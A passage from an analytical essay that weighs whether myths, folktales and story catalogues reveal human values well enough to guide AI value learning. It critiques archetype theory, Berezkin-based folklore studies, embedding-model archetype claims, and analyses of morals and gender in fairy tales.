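Jung compared archetypes to instincts. Birds build nests and eels find their way to the Bermudas without instruction, and he thought people similarly inherit ways of perceiving and acting. He was impressed early on by the case of a psychiatric patient in Zurich who described a phallus coming out of the sun and producing the wind. Jung had just translated an ancient text containing the same image.

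In 1947 Jung distinguished the archetypal image, which varies with culture, from the "archetype-as-such", which has no content. One inherited pattern could then appear as a wizard in one country and a wise grandmother in another. The Jungian analyst Jean Knox objects that no pattern can be entirely free of content. A hero archetype, for example, must have something to do with heroes.

Campbell, who drew on Jung, claimed that hero myths everywhere follow one pattern, the hero's journey. This claim is easier to test than Jung's theory, because a reader can look for hero myths that don't fit the pattern.

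### Selective examples and loose patterns

Jung could not prove that his patients had never come across the images they described. The psychologist Raya Jones, whom Roesler cites, also points out that if the image of the sun's phallus were inborn, it should appear in more than one patient and one ancient text.

Jung also chose which evidence to publish. He illustrated the stages of his theory with about 80 of the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's dreams, but Pauli recorded about 1,300, according to Roesler's January 2026 article *Critique of archetype theory*. Someone could probably find 80 among them that fit a rival theory.

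Jung's interpretations were also flexible. When a man with vertigo dreamed of a monster shaped like a lobster, Jung concluded that the man's nervous system was rebelling against his conscious attitude, because a lobster has only that kind of nervous system. He could probably have made almost any animal fit the theory. Jungians have called snakes, marriage, the cross, initiation rites and the experience of being held "archetypal".

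Folklorists have similar complaints about Campbell. Barre Toelken, quoted in Patheos' *Why Folklorists Hate Joseph Campbell’s Work*, argued that anyone who believes in a universal hero myth has to suppress thousands of stories. In one of them, "The Sun's Myth", a powerful man's egotistical quest destroys his culture instead of renewing it. Alan Dundes, another American folklorist, objected that Campbell assembled his pattern from pieces of many stories and never showed all of it in one hero's life. Earlier scholars had at least started from definite, though short, lists of heroes. Johann Georg von Hahn used 14 in 1876, and Otto Rank used 15 in *The Myth of the Birth of the Hero* (1909).

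Dundes was open to universals, and in *Earth-Diver Creation Myth* he expected psychology to help anthropologists discover them. He criticized Campbell's pattern because nobody could check it.

How common a pattern seems also depends on how broadly someone describes it. Thompson classified trolls as ogres, as *Finding Trolls Under Bridges* notes, and so turned a Scandinavian creature into a type found in many more places. Berezkin lists the tale of the kind and unkind girls as one motif, present in 169 traditions, but Michalopoulos and Xue point out that this entry covers 700 variants that other researchers have studied in Europe. A machine would learn nothing about anyone from a label that fits every story, such as a character who wants something and runs into difficulty.

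### Whether anyone can inherit a story

In 2012, Roesler argued that people cannot inherit anything as complex as the hero myth, because they have only about 24,000 genes, genes encode proteins rather than symbols, and newborns do not yet have the mental structures to represent symbols.

The number of human genes is weaker evidence against inherited archetypes than it seems, because birds have no more genes than people do and still inherit much of their nest-building. A better reason for doubt is that researchers know of no inherited pattern as elaborate as the hero myth. The inborn tendencies they have found are much simpler. Infants look longer at shapes that resemble faces, and people develop phobias of snakes far more readily than of rabbits, even if they have never encountered a snake. That fear may help explain why so many myths contain snakes, but it does not determine whether the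 snake in a story is a devil, a healer or a bringer of rain.

Jung's defenders have responded in different ways. Anthony Stevens stays closest to the original theory and points out that infants everywhere become attached to a caretaker, in the same four patterns. *Comments on the 2018 IAAP Conference on Archetype Theory* (Goodwyn, 2019) also defends a biological approach. Knox thinks genes only direct an infant's attention, and that infants everywhere then learn similar simple patterns because the important features of their surroundings are the same.

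Peter Saunders and Patricia Skar go further and treat the archetype as a process. They draw on an experiment in which people repeatedly reproduced a pattern of dots from memory until it stopped changing. Different people ended up with similar patterns, although none of them had inherited an image of the dots. Stories might settle into similar shapes in the same way. In *What Sort of a Thing is an Archetype*, Skar (2025) complains that other Jungians have confused this theory with their own.

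The newer theories are more plausible than Jung's because they assume that less is inherited genetically, but they also explain less. Roesler notes that nobody has shown how Knox's simple patterns could develop into the hero's journey. He also doubts that infants' surroundings are similar enough to produce the same patterns in everyone, since ways of raising children differ and some caretakers are drunk or neglectful. Even if Knox is right, a developer would have little need for a library of myths to teach an AI system that infants want comfort.

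Roesler has changed his mind about what explains the parallels between myths. In 2012 he reported that anthropologists had rejected migration as an explanation because some peoples with similar myths could never have met. Roesler and Sotirova-Kohli then found empirical evidence for psychological archetypes (*The psychological inheritance of mankind*, 2013). He later reviewed archetype theory for the IAAP, the international association of Jungians, which announced the result in *Development of reconceptualizations of archetype theory*. By 2026 he attributed the parallels to migration, contact and similar living conditions, and had rejected Jung's biological and anthropological claims. He still calls himself a Jungian and believes that therapy sets off a universal process of psychological change.

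His criticism is somewhat more credible because he trains Jungian analysts and once argued for the other side. But his change of mind also shows that people can read the same parallels in opposite ways, depending on how far they think stories can spread.

### How far motifs spread

Berezkin's catalogue can be used to measure how widely motifs are shared. Its most widespread motif, the in-laws' tasks, occurs in 37 per cent of the traditions, but the median motif occurs in only about 2 per cent. The catalogue omits motifs found in a single tradition, which makes folklore look more widely shared than it is, while gaps in collecting make it look less so.

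Kim, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Deeply nested structure of mythological traditions worldwide*, used the catalogue to see which traditions resemble each other. Their program grouped about 1,000 traditions by which of nearly 3,000 motifs occur in each, with no information about geography, language or history. When it made two groups, one lay entirely in Africa, Europe and Asia, and the other covered the Americas, Oceania and parts of Africa and Asia. When it made 16, the groups roughly matched the regions that zoologists use for birds, mammals and amphibians.

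Kim and colleagues also found that the similarity between two traditions falls with the distance $x$ between them, approximately as

$$s(x)\propto e^{-x/x_0},\qquad x_0 = 2{,}725\text{ km}$$

Two traditions 2,725 km apart are about 37 per cent as similar as close neighbours. We would expect this decline with distance if people inherit stories from their ancestors and borrow them from their neighbours. If people were born with these motifs, distance should make little difference.

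Michalopoulos and Xue also found that groups living near earthquake zones have more motifs about earthquakes. But region explains only about 4 per cent of the variation in motifs, and language families within regions explain about another 4 per cent. The rest, roughly nine tenths, is variation between traditions in the same region and language family. Some of that must exist because stories were collected more thoroughly from some traditions than from others.

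Nearly half of the motifs are typical of only one or two of the 16 groups. Four are typical of all 16: the in-laws' tasks, a female sun, a mysterious housekeeper, and a chase in which the person fleeing puts obstacles in the pursuer's way. None of these is the hero's journey. Jung's trickster has more support, because a trickster who is a fox, jackal or coyote is among the few motifs that Kim and colleagues call keystones.

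Motifs about the sun, moon and earth tend to be more widespread than those about adventures and tricks. This is discouraging for value learning, because adventures and tricks show people wanting things and dealing with one another, while a motif such as whether the sun is male or female reveals little about what anyone wants.

Kim and colleagues admit that they cannot tell from their analysis why a few motifs are found everywhere. The first people to leave Africa may have taken tales of difficult in-laws with them, or societies may have invented them independently because people everywhere have in-laws. Neither explanation requires an inborn image of a father-in-law. Kim and colleagues favour common ancestry, because the relationships between the 16 groups match the order in which people settled the world much better than 1,000 random arrangements do. This is good evidence for common ancestry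 across the catalogue as a whole, but it doesn't settle the origin of a motif found everywhere, because both explanations predict that such a motif would appear in every group.

### Looking for archetypes in an embedding model

Researchers have also looked for archetypes inside AI models. *MythoSemantic* (2026) describes a tool that finds parallels between myths using an embedding model, which turns passages into vectors so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. Word2vec did much the same for single words in Quixote. The paper calls the term "motif" vague and offers the results as a starting point for anthropologists.

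In *The Mathematical Collective Unconscious*, Breen (2026) makes the bolder claim that these models contain stable regions corresponding to Jung's archetypes. Breen wrote short definitions of the Hero, the Mentor, the Shadow and the Trickster, and converted them into vectors with an OpenAI embedding model. GPT-4o wrote 250 short texts for each archetype in each of three languages. Breen assigned each text to the definition with the most similar vector, then did the same with Shmoop study-guide passages about literary characters. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows the score for always giving the most common label.

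| Texts | Number | Correct | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, by GPT-4o | 1,000 | 79.2% | 25% |
| Mandarin, by GPT-4o | 1,000 | 78.5% | 25% |
| Hindi, by GPT-4o | 1,000 | 44.3% | 25% |
| Study guides | 311 | 31.2% | 32.2% |
| Study guides, revised method | 229 | 35.8% | 43.7% |

The high scores come from texts that GPT-4o had written to fit the archetypes, which Breen acknowledges is circular. On the study guides, the method did worse than a program that answered "Mentor" every time, although its agreement with the human labels was slightly better than chance. Some of those labels were poor. Breen had counted bystanders and witnesses as Shadows along with the villains, and the method recognised only 8 of the 100 Shadow passages in the first test.

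Breen's other experiments are no more convincing. In one, adding unrelated text changed the vector of a passage about an accountant more than the vectors of the four archetypes. Breen took this as a sign that archetypes are unusually stable, but one accountant is a weak basis for comparison, and in the study guides the archetypes were no more stable than bystanders. Breen also sorted 16,444 paragraphs from Andrew Lang's fairy-tale collections among five archetypes, the original four plus a Threshold Guardian. Each received between 15 and 23 per cent of the paragraphs. Breen attributes this balance to the social purpose of myth, but random sorting would give each about 20 per cent, and nobody had labelled the paragraphs to check the results.

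Breen claims that the regions depend more on a story's structure than on its vocabulary, but Breen's own test suggests, if anything, that they depend mostly on vocabulary. When Breen scrambled the words of the study-guide summaries, the gap in similarity between the best and second-best archetype grew from 0.007 to 0.089. The best match was therefore more clear-cut when the story no longer made sense.

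Even a perfect score would not show that archetypes are inborn. A model could probably also group descriptions of people by star sign, but this would not show that birthdays determine character. The text used to train such models almost certainly includes Jung, Campbell, screenwriting manuals based on Campbell, and plots that follow those manuals. A model would learn to group mentors together whether people were born with the idea of a mentor, one culture invented it and others borrowed it, or it became popular only in the twentieth century.

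The model's score fell by 35 points in Hindi, although Hindi speakers presumably inherit the same kind of mind as English speakers. Breen suggests that the model had seen less Hindi text, in which case the test was measuring the model's training. Breen calls the model a mirror of human storytelling and does not claim that it has a psyche, but a model that reflects stories cannot show where they came from.

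### Agreement about right and wrong

The evidence that people share some values is better, and it comes from ethnography rather than stories. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse studied ethnographers' reports on 60 societies. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. They looked for passages that indicated whether people considered such behaviour good or bad. In 961 of 962 cases, people considered it good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance.

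This study avoids two weaknesses of the work on archetypes. The researchers chose the seven behaviours in advance, so the reports could have proved them wrong. The reports also describe what people approve of, which Berezkin's motifs do not. However, most of the ethnographers were outsiders, and the researchers did not find evidence for all seven values in every society.

In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to 256 societies in *Moral universals*. They listed words associated with each of the seven values and used software to count them in ethnographers' accounts of morality in the 196 additional societies. They again found most of the values in most societies. This broadens the evidence more than it strengthens it, because counting words is cruder than reading. A word such as "brave" can appear in a passage whether people admire bravery or laugh at it.

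None of this supports Jung, since people who live in groups could learn the value of returning favours without inheriting it. The evidence would still give a machine a reasonable prior about what people approve of, but it would not help much when values conflict. If a woman's brother wants a job at her company and another applicant is better qualified, she may care about both family and fairness. An assistant could not work out which matters more to her from the fact that almost everyone approves of both.

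### What would settle the matter

To test whether an archetype is widespread, researchers would have to define it before reading the stories. They could take a random sample of stories from many traditions, including stories found in only one tradition, and give it to readers who do not know the theory. For comparison, the readers would also look for patterns the researchers had made up, such as a stranger returning a lost tool. If they found the hero's journey in most traditions, and far more often than equally detailed made-up patterns, that would support Campbell's claim.

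Showing that an archetype is inborn would be much harder, because every adult has already heard stories. Researchers could adapt the experiment with the dots by asking people from societies that have little contact with each other to retell an unfamiliar story from memory, each working from the previous person's version. If the story drifted towards local tales in each society, culture would be the better explanation. If it drifted towards the same plot everywhere, even where local folklore lacked that plot, the drift would probably be due in part to how people's minds work. They might still have acquired the tendency from experiences that everyone has, as Knox suggests.

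A developer does not need to wait for researchers to settle whether archetypes are shared across cultures. Whatever its origin, an archetype label would be useful if it helped a model predict the choices of people in several cultures more accurately than the model could from the unlabelled stories alone.

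## Whether stories record what people want

Some features of a society's traditional stories predict how its people think and live today. Michalopoulos and Xue found that people are more trusting where tricksters tend to fail in the stories, and take more risks where heroes tend to win their contests. They also found that fewer women are in the labour force where men dominate the stories. This is the best evidence that stories contain information about values, but it is less clear that they record what people want.

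### Tricksters, contests and women

Because Berezkin recorded no morals, Michalopoulos and Xue hired online workers to judge the characters' conduct. A word search found 281 motifs about cheating, deceiving or tricking. An average of 15 workers read each motif and decided whether the character behaved antisocially and, if so, whether the character succeeded. In one motif, found in 26 societies, an impostor takes credit for a hero's deeds until a powerful woman from another world finds the real hero and punishes or rejects the impostor. Every worker who read it classed the impostor as antisocial and unsuccessful. The trickster succeeded in 46 per cent of the 224 motifs with antisocial behaviour and failed in 36 per cent.

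They then scored each country by the share of its motifs in which tricksters fail minus the share in which they don't. The scores run from −11.3 per cent in Togo to 4.2 per cent in Bahrain. They made a similar score from 87 motifs about contests and challenges. In one, a hero kills a dragon, and in another, a strong man challenges God and is chained to a mountain forever. A third score, for male dominance, is higher where men appear more often than women as violent and physically active, and less often as submissive and busy at home.

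Comparing countries has an obvious weakness. Honest courts might make people trusting whatever stories they tell. Michalopoulos and Xue therefore also studied adults in the European Social Survey who were born in the country where they were interviewed, but whose parents had both come from the same foreign country. They used an equation of this form:

$$y_i=a_{c,r}+\beta F_o+\gamma X_i+\varepsilon_i$$

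Here $y_i$ is a person's answer, $F_o$ is the folklore score of their parents' country, and $\beta$ measures how much answers change with that score. The term $a_{c,r}$ is the same for everyone interviewed in one country in one round of the survey, so the comparison is between people such as the French-born child of Moroccans and the French-born child of Romanians, who live under the same courts and police. The other controls, $X_i$, are the number of publications behind the parents' folklore, the date of the earliest one and, in some versions, the person's age, sex, health and religion. $\varepsilon_i$ is the variation that the other terms don't account for.

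The table shows $\beta$ for the main results, with standard errors in brackets. Chance alone rarely produces an estimate more than twice its standard error. The further controls are continent for the country results and personal characteristics for the individual results.

| Motifs | What they predict | Sample | Basic controls | Further controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricksters fail | Trust | 104 countries | 1.86 (0.48) | 1.54 (0.54) |
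| Tricksters fail | Trust | 6,554 children of immigrants | 1.10 (0.37) | 1.07 (0.40) |
| Contests end badly | Willingness to take risks | 76 countries | – | −9.56 (2.72) |
| Contests end badly | Self-employment | 6,063 children of immigrants | −1.87 (0.40) | −1.40 (0.39) |
| Men dominate | Women in the labour force | 174 countries | −111.9 (22.2) | −108.9 (25.2) |
| Men dominate | Being a housewife | 3,468 daughters of immigrants | 0.57 (0.18) | 0.42 (0.17) |

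The outcomes have different scales, so the rows can't be compared. In the fifth row, a country whose male dominance score is one percentage point higher has a female labour force participation rate about 1.1 percentage points lower.

These links are impressive because they hold among people who grew up in the same country, so present-day institutions cannot easily explain them. Some of the other results are weaker. Michalopoulos and Xue say that tales of harmful contests are associated with less willingness to take risks, but taken alone these tales have a coefficient of −5.1 with a standard error of 4.9, which could easily be chance. Tales of successful heroes account for more of the effect. The researchers also chose contests partly because a program searching thousands of words had already picked "competition" as a predictor of the same survey answers about risk. Self-employment is a fairer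 test because it comes from a different survey.

The same word search did poorly on other values. It usually found nothing that predicted altruism, and the words it picked for patience had no obvious connection to it. Stories may contain little about these values, or counting words may be too crude a way to find them.

Michalopoulos and Xue reason that people who tell stories about tricksters being punished have little tolerance for cheating and can therefore trust one another. But people surrounded by cheats might tell the same stories as warnings. The survey results fit the first explanation better, but an AI system with only the stories could not have determined which was right.

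### From a people to a person

The surveys did not record which stories the children of immigrants had heard. Their parents may have taught them to trust people by example, in which case the folklore only indicates where the family came from. Michalopoulos and Xue suggest that folklore may be one way norms pass between generations.

A developer who only wants to predict what a user values might not care how the effect arises, but would care how large it is. Even with all the controls, the equation explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in trust among the children of immigrants, so most of the variation is between people with the same predicted level of trust.

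In Israel, for example, 21 per cent of people whose parents came from Romania are self-employed, compared with 12 per cent of those whose parents came from Morocco. As the theory predicts, characters get out of difficult situations unharmed more often in Romanian folklore than in Moroccan. But knowing the folklore would not help an assistant guess whether a particular user was self-employed. Its best guess would be "no" for both groups, which would be right 79 per cent of the time for users with Romanian parents and 88 per cent for those with Moroccan parents.

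A person can also be self-employed without wanting to be. A woman may stay at home because she prefers it or because her husband forbids her to work, and she counts as a housewife either way. Sons and daughters of immigrants from countries with male-dominated folklore were also more likely to agree that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. That belief is closer to a value, but it is a norm about who should work, and a woman can accept it and still wish she had a job.

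Stories often describe things that people simply have to live with. The peoples with the most earthquake motifs presumably do not want earthquakes.

### Values and women in fairy tales

Berezkin's entries are only a sentence or two long, so other researchers have looked for values in complete tales. *A Moral- and Event-Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2022) analysed 624 tales by computer and found 4,405 male characters and 2,125 female ones. The verbs most typical of women included "weep", "comb" and "bake", while those typical of men included "hunt", "destroy" and "judge". The events that tend to come before marriage also differ, with weeping typical for women and killing for men.

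An AI system that took the verbs that stories use for women as a record of what women want would conclude that women like to weep. Those verbs are better evidence of what storytellers expected to happen to women.

Zhou and colleagues also scored the sentences about each character using a dictionary that links words to five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They report that women are more associated with care and men with authority, but the differences are tiny. For care, the average score was 0.111 for women and 0.109 for men. They also found differences between cultures, but knew the culture of only 161 tales, including just 15 Irish ones.

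Counting words can also confuse the subject of a story with its values. Morollon Diaz-Faes, Ribeiro Murteira and Ruskov (2024), in *Values That Are Explicitly Present in Fairy Tales*, searched 90 German, Italian and Portuguese tales for words they had linked to particular values. Nearly a quarter of the matches were for "mother" and related words, which they counted as signs of benevolence. They included negative references such as "stepmother", reasoning that the opposite of a value still refers to it. A tale about a woman who mistreats her stepchildren could therefore add to the score for benevolence.

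Morollon Diaz-Faes and colleagues checked the matches by reading the tales and caught some errors. For example, they had taken "faith" to mean piety, but in these tales it always meant loyalty. Their conclusion that all three traditions communicate benevolence is still too strong. The tales are about kindness and cruelty, but that does not show how much the tellers valued kindness compared with, say, money. They themselves cite the scholar Jack Zipes, who argues that the Grimms' heroes mostly want to survive and get rich, and help others when they expect something in return.

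Mitran, Wu and Piper (2025), in *Probing Narrative Morals*, replaced word counts with a questionnaire about the main character's actions, such as whether they show care for others or betray someone. Five North American students with training in literature answered it for 50 stories. Their agreement was only 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much more on whether the story portrayed the character as a hero or a villain. The average correlation between two students was 0.70 on that question and 0.37 on questions about purity. As with *Goofus & Gallant*, readers agreed more about who was good than about which values were involved.

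The case of Robin Hood shows that knowing whom a story favours is not enough to infer a value. Mitran and colleagues then had language models answer the questionnaire for 2,697 folktales from 55 countries, and found a similar mix of values in most regions. Some of this similarity may come from the models. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) found that the morals language models draw from stories vary much less between languages than the morals people draw.

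### What makes a story last

A story enters a library only if people remember it and pass it on, which they may do for reasons unrelated to its values. In *Memory and Mystery*, Norenzayan, Atran and colleagues (2006) searched the web for the Grimms' 200 tales and compared 21 of the most popular with 21 obscure ones of similar length. "Cinderella" appeared on 34,430 pages, while the obscure tales averaged 148. Two raters then counted the elements in each tale that break basic expectations about the world, such as a talking wolf. Of the 17 tales with two or three such elements, 13 were popular, compared with 8 of the 25 tales with fewer or more.

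Students rated the popular tales as clearly more memorable than the obscure ones (5.03 versus 4.13 out of 7). They also rated them slightly higher for containing a moral lesson (4.76 versus 4.23), but that difference could be chance. The memory result is weaker than it looks, because the students already knew many of the popular tales, and familiar stories are easier to remember. The researchers also settled on "two or three" after seeing the data. According to *Counterintuitiveness in Folktales*, later experiments on whether people remember counterintuitive elements better have had mixed results.

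The exact recipe is therefore doubtful, but Norenzayan and colleagues are probably right that being easy to remember helps a tale survive. This affects which wants a library contains. A woman who wants a quiet evening and gets one doesn't make much of a story, because nothing disrupts her plans. People retell stories about kingdoms, even though most of them probably want to be left alone more often than they want to rule one.

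Stories also serve the people who tell and collect them. The Grimms hoped to present a purely German tradition, free of French influence, and other nineteenth-century collectors had similar national aims. The folktale scholar D. L. Ashliman, quoted in *Folklore and Moral Foundations*, says that the morals of fairy tales usually centre on preserving existing values and social stability. Such morals suit people who are already comfortable, so a tale that praises a patient servant may reflect what masters wanted more than what servants wanted.

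The anthropologist William Bascom, whom Michalopoulos and Xue cite, gave folklore four functions: teaching a culture's attitudes, supporting its norms, maintaining its identity, and letting people escape its restrictions. Stories told for escape will be full of conduct that their tellers normally forbid. A tale about a peasant who marries a princess might express a wish, warn against ambition or make fun of kings, and the plot could be the same in each case.

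### The rabbit and the tar baby

In a version of the tar baby story summarised by the University of North Carolina, Brer Fox asks Brer Rabbit to help dig a well. Rabbit refuses and promises not to drink from it, but steals the water at night. Fox makes a figure out of tar and leaves it on the path. Rabbit greets it, takes offence when it doesn't reply, hits it to teach it some manners, and gets stuck. While Fox considers how to kill him, Rabbit begs not to be thrown into the briar patch. Fox throws him in, and Rabbit escapes.

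Suppose a machine has to infer whether the people who told this story approved of taking the water. They may have told it as a warning against idleness. In an outline by Bryan Wagner (2017), who wrote a history of the tale, the rabbit sings, smokes and drinks wine all summer while the wolf works in his fields. The rabbit then steals from the wolf all winter. On this reading, the tellers valued hard work, thought the theft was wrong and were pleased to see the thief caught.

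They may instead have told it as a protest. Jefferson Public Radio (2017) reports that Wagner calls the tale "a collective work in political philosophy". It is about who controls food and water when slavery, colonialism and the loss of common land have overturned the old rules. If the fox has fenced off water that everyone used to share, the rabbit is taking back what was his. The tellers would then have thought the theft was justified, and the escape would be the point of the story.

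The protest reading does not easily explain the many versions in which the animals dig the well together and the rabbit steals from all of them. Michigan Public (2017) quotes Wagner's description of the rabbit as "a selfish hustler" and asks why the rabbit is so likeable. Perhaps listeners enjoyed the theft because it was wrong. Someone who has spent all day working for other people can enjoy hearing about a rabbit who won't, and still be furious with a neighbour who behaves the same way. If so, the story is an escape in Bascom's sense, and a machine that took it as approval of stealing water would learn the opposite of what the tellers believed.

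These readings conflict, but each could be right about a different teller. Wagner says that no summary fits the hundreds of versions. In *Brer Rabbit and the Tar Girl* (2019), a version collected on the Sea Islands of South Carolina in 1919, the well belongs to Wolf, and Rabbit and his children carry off water all night. The storyteller, Toby Byas, was born around 1844, about two decades before slavery ended there. His audience might have seen Rabbit as a father providing for his family, but the printed text does not record how they reacted.

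Even a simple label depends on where the story stops. Joel Chandler Harris, whose 1880 collection made the tar-baby tale famous in the United States, put the rabbit's capture in one story and its escape in another (EBSCO, *The Wonderful Tar-Baby Story by Joel Chandler Harris*). A worker using Michalopoulos and Xue's categories would probably call the rabbit unsuccessful after reading only the first story and successful after reading both. The same tale could therefore count for or against a country's trustworthiness.

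Xue acknowledges part of this problem in an LSE blog article. Their method assumes that all uses of a motif have something in common, and it ignores the performer's emotions and the audience's reactions. Averaging over dozens of motifs can cancel out some misreadings, which may be why the results for whole countries hold up. A machine that draws a lesson from a single story can't correct its misreadings this way.

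### Whose stories, and from which century

The people who collected the stories often had little in common with the people who told them. For the median society in Berezkin's catalogue, the earliest source dates from 1904. Michalopoulos and Xue say that many early collectors were missionaries or curious intellectuals, and Xue adds that they worked at a time when colonialist and racist views prevailed. Michalopoulos and Xue also cite a study that dates "Beauty and the Beast" and "Rumpelstiltskin" to between 2,500 and 6,000 years ago. An AI system that learned from such stories could therefore attribute the concerns of ancient storytellers and the tastes of early collectors to people living now.

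Michalopoulos and Xue reasonably reply that the stories still predict attitudes today. If the collectors had invented or distorted most of what they published, it would be hard to explain why the stories predict the answers of people interviewed in Europe a century later. Michalopoulos and Xue also controlled for how many publications Berezkin used and when the first appeared.

This shows that the collections contain real information about societies, but not that they contain everyone's wishes. The folklorist Mary Ellen Brown, whom they also cite, warns that collectors choose their informants and that a collector's background affects which stories get written down. Suppose the stories about obedient wives were mostly told by men to male collectors. The stories could predict women's position very well, because the men who told them also ran the households, and still be a poor guide to what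 the wives wanted. Adding recent fiction would update the library and include more women, but published novelists are an unusual group too.

### Who chooses the good stories

A developer might leave out the tales about obedient wives, as Frazier and colleagues left out the misogynistic entries in *Plotto*. But that choice is circular, as it was for the pharmacy stories, because it requires a view about how wives should live that the developer did not get from the tales.

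Michalopoulos and Xue tried to avoid this circle. They asked workers whether male and female characters fitted common stereotypes, rather than whether they behaved well or badly, because judgments of good and bad behavior would have depended on the workers' own values. But they could not avoid the circle with tricksters, because the workers had to decide what counts as antisocial.

A developer could avoid choosing by using every story, as Riedl prefers, but the machine would then learn from a collection in which men outnumber women two to one and do most of the judging. A better reply is that choosing stories requires much less knowledge than the stories contain. Parents can pick good books for their children without being able to define kindness, and the children may learn things from the books that the parents never thought of. Similarly, a developer could start from a few judgements that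 hardly anyone disputes, such as that cruelty is bad, and rely on the stories for subtler matters like how to refuse an invitation without hurting someone.

This reply works for values most people already share. It also requires the person who chose the stories to learn from them where their own values are wrong, but that person is most likely to leave out the stories that contradict those values. The people the machine is meant to serve would probably have to correct the chooser instead.

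### A test with swapped libraries

Researchers could measure how much stories reveal about what people want by testing whether stories help a language model predict people's choices. They would recruit a few hundred people in each of several societies, observe choices that matter to them, ask for their reasons, and ask a year later whether they were glad of what they had chosen. The model would then try to predict the choices and reasons. In one condition it would have only basic facts such as age, sex and country. In another it would also have stories from the person's own society, and in a third those stories would be replaced by the same number from a different society.

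If only the stories from the person's own society improved the predictions, those stories would contain information about what people in that society want. If both sets improved the predictions equally, the model would have learned only about people in general. The stories would have to be newly recorded, because the model may already have been trained on any published collection. The researchers should also state in advance what they expect each motif to predict, so they could not decide afterwards whether a punished trickster indicates trust or suspicion.

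The most informative cases would be those where a person's wishes conflict with what others expect. For example, an eldest son might want to train as a nurse when his family assumes he will take over the farm. In many traditional stories the dutiful son stays, while in many others a son leaves home and makes his fortune. A model that relied on either kind of story could correctly predict what he will do and still be wrong about what he wants.

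## Whether knowing the stories amounts to understanding people

Any current language model would recognize the eldest son who wants to become a nurse as a type of character, but it might still misjudge a real one who asks for its advice.

The worry about story libraries involves four abilities, which call for different tests.

| Ability | In the case of the eldest son | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
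| Containing the stories | The model can retell tales of sons who stay and sons who leave | Ask for plots and names from a catalogue |
| Naming motives and morals | It can explain that one son acts from duty and another from ambition | Compare its answers with those of human readers |
| Predicting what a real person wants | It guesses from what this son has said that he wants to be a nurse | Compare its guesses with answers it has not seen |
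| Noticing a departure from the pattern | It recognises that he differs from most sons in his position, or asks him | Score it on people who differ from the majority |

A library can most directly provide stories and labels for the motives in them. An assistant that acts for someone also needs to predict what that person wants and notice when the usual pattern doesn't fit.

### Words and what they stand for

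Some philosophers doubt that reading alone could produce understanding. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, which asks how a system's symbols could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Someone who looks up the word for "horse" finds only more Chinese words, and looking those up never connects any of them to an actual horse. Similarly, a machine that looks up "homesick" may find many stories of exile without ever connecting the word to the feeling.

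Emily Bender and Alexander Koller renewed the argument in 2020, applying it to language models, and *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) calls their view the most commonly accepted one. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) adds that people may build even abstract ideas out of bodily experience. For example, we speak of "grasping" a point, but a system trained only on text has no experience of physically grasping anything.

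Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that people also learn many words without meeting the things they stand for. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others, some of whom had handled it. A language model is one more link in this chain of testimony. Its training text also preserves some of the world's structure. After seeing a few colour names paired with numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could work out the codes for other colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that a matching structure is not enough alone, because some match can be found between almost any two sets of things, so their argument also depends on the link through testimony.

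This reply works well for stories, since much of what anyone knows about exile or war comes from other people's accounts. But readers also draw on their own experience, and someone who has never been exiled has probably missed somebody. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) treats words as pointers, so a system loses whatever it cannot find in its own perception. If that is right, the word "homesick" may convey less to a machine than to a reader with memories of home.

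Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model with grounded words understands anything. Grounding also would not guarantee good judgement about a particular person. A neighbour who has grieved may misjudge what the widow wants to do about the phone, while a counsellor who has never lost anyone may get it right. Researchers do not need to agree on what words mean before testing whether a machine can get it right too.

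### What a narrator's word is worth

Stories seem to avoid the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found in behaviour, because a narrator can state the motive. If the narrator of a story about the poker game says Alice called because she wanted Bob's affection, that is why she called.

But this certainty holds only inside the story. A real card player has no narrator, so a machine that applies the story to her has to assume that real people want what narrators say characters want. That assumption is fair for hunger or jealousy but poor where fiction has its own conventions, such as villains who enjoy being wicked. Stated motives therefore move the ambiguity from the character to the narrator, who may have chosen the motive because it was true to life or because it made a better scene.

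The machine still learns which motives people find believable. Few stories are about poker players who want to lose money for its own sake, so the most absurd explanation of Alice's behaviour becomes unlikely. But the stories cannot show whether a particular Alice wants Bob's money or his affection.

People who narrate their own lives are in a better position than novelists, but they can also be wrong about their motives. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people often make moral judgements by intuition and work out the reasons afterwards. The son may say he stayed on the farm out of duty when he was really afraid to leave.

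### Characters are easier to read than people

In *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories*, Rashkin, Bosselut and colleagues (2018) called inferring characters' motives and feelings trivial for humans but "remarkably hard for machines". To teach machines to do it, they built a large collection of labelled stories, each describing five everyday events. Annotators described each character's state of mind in their own words and also chose from psychologists' lists of needs, motives and basic emotions, according to *CHARET* (2021), which used the collection to test a program for tracking emotions.

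Language models have since made the task much easier, as GPT-4o's labels for *Goofus & Gallant* suggest. These tests measure agreement with readers, which is a sensible standard for an invented character, who has no wants beyond those the text supports. But readers of a real person's story can all agree about what she wants and still be wrong.

Real people's personalities are also less obvious than those of characters in stories. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) had language models write long life stories to match personality profiles, then had other models infer the personality scores from the stories. The inferred scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.37 to 0.53 in earlier attempts to infer personality from real people's words. Differences in length and method may explain part of the gap. But a model asked to write about a shy man will probably mention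 his shyness repeatedly, even though a real shy man may talk about football for an hour without bringing it up.

### Explaining a concept without being able to use it

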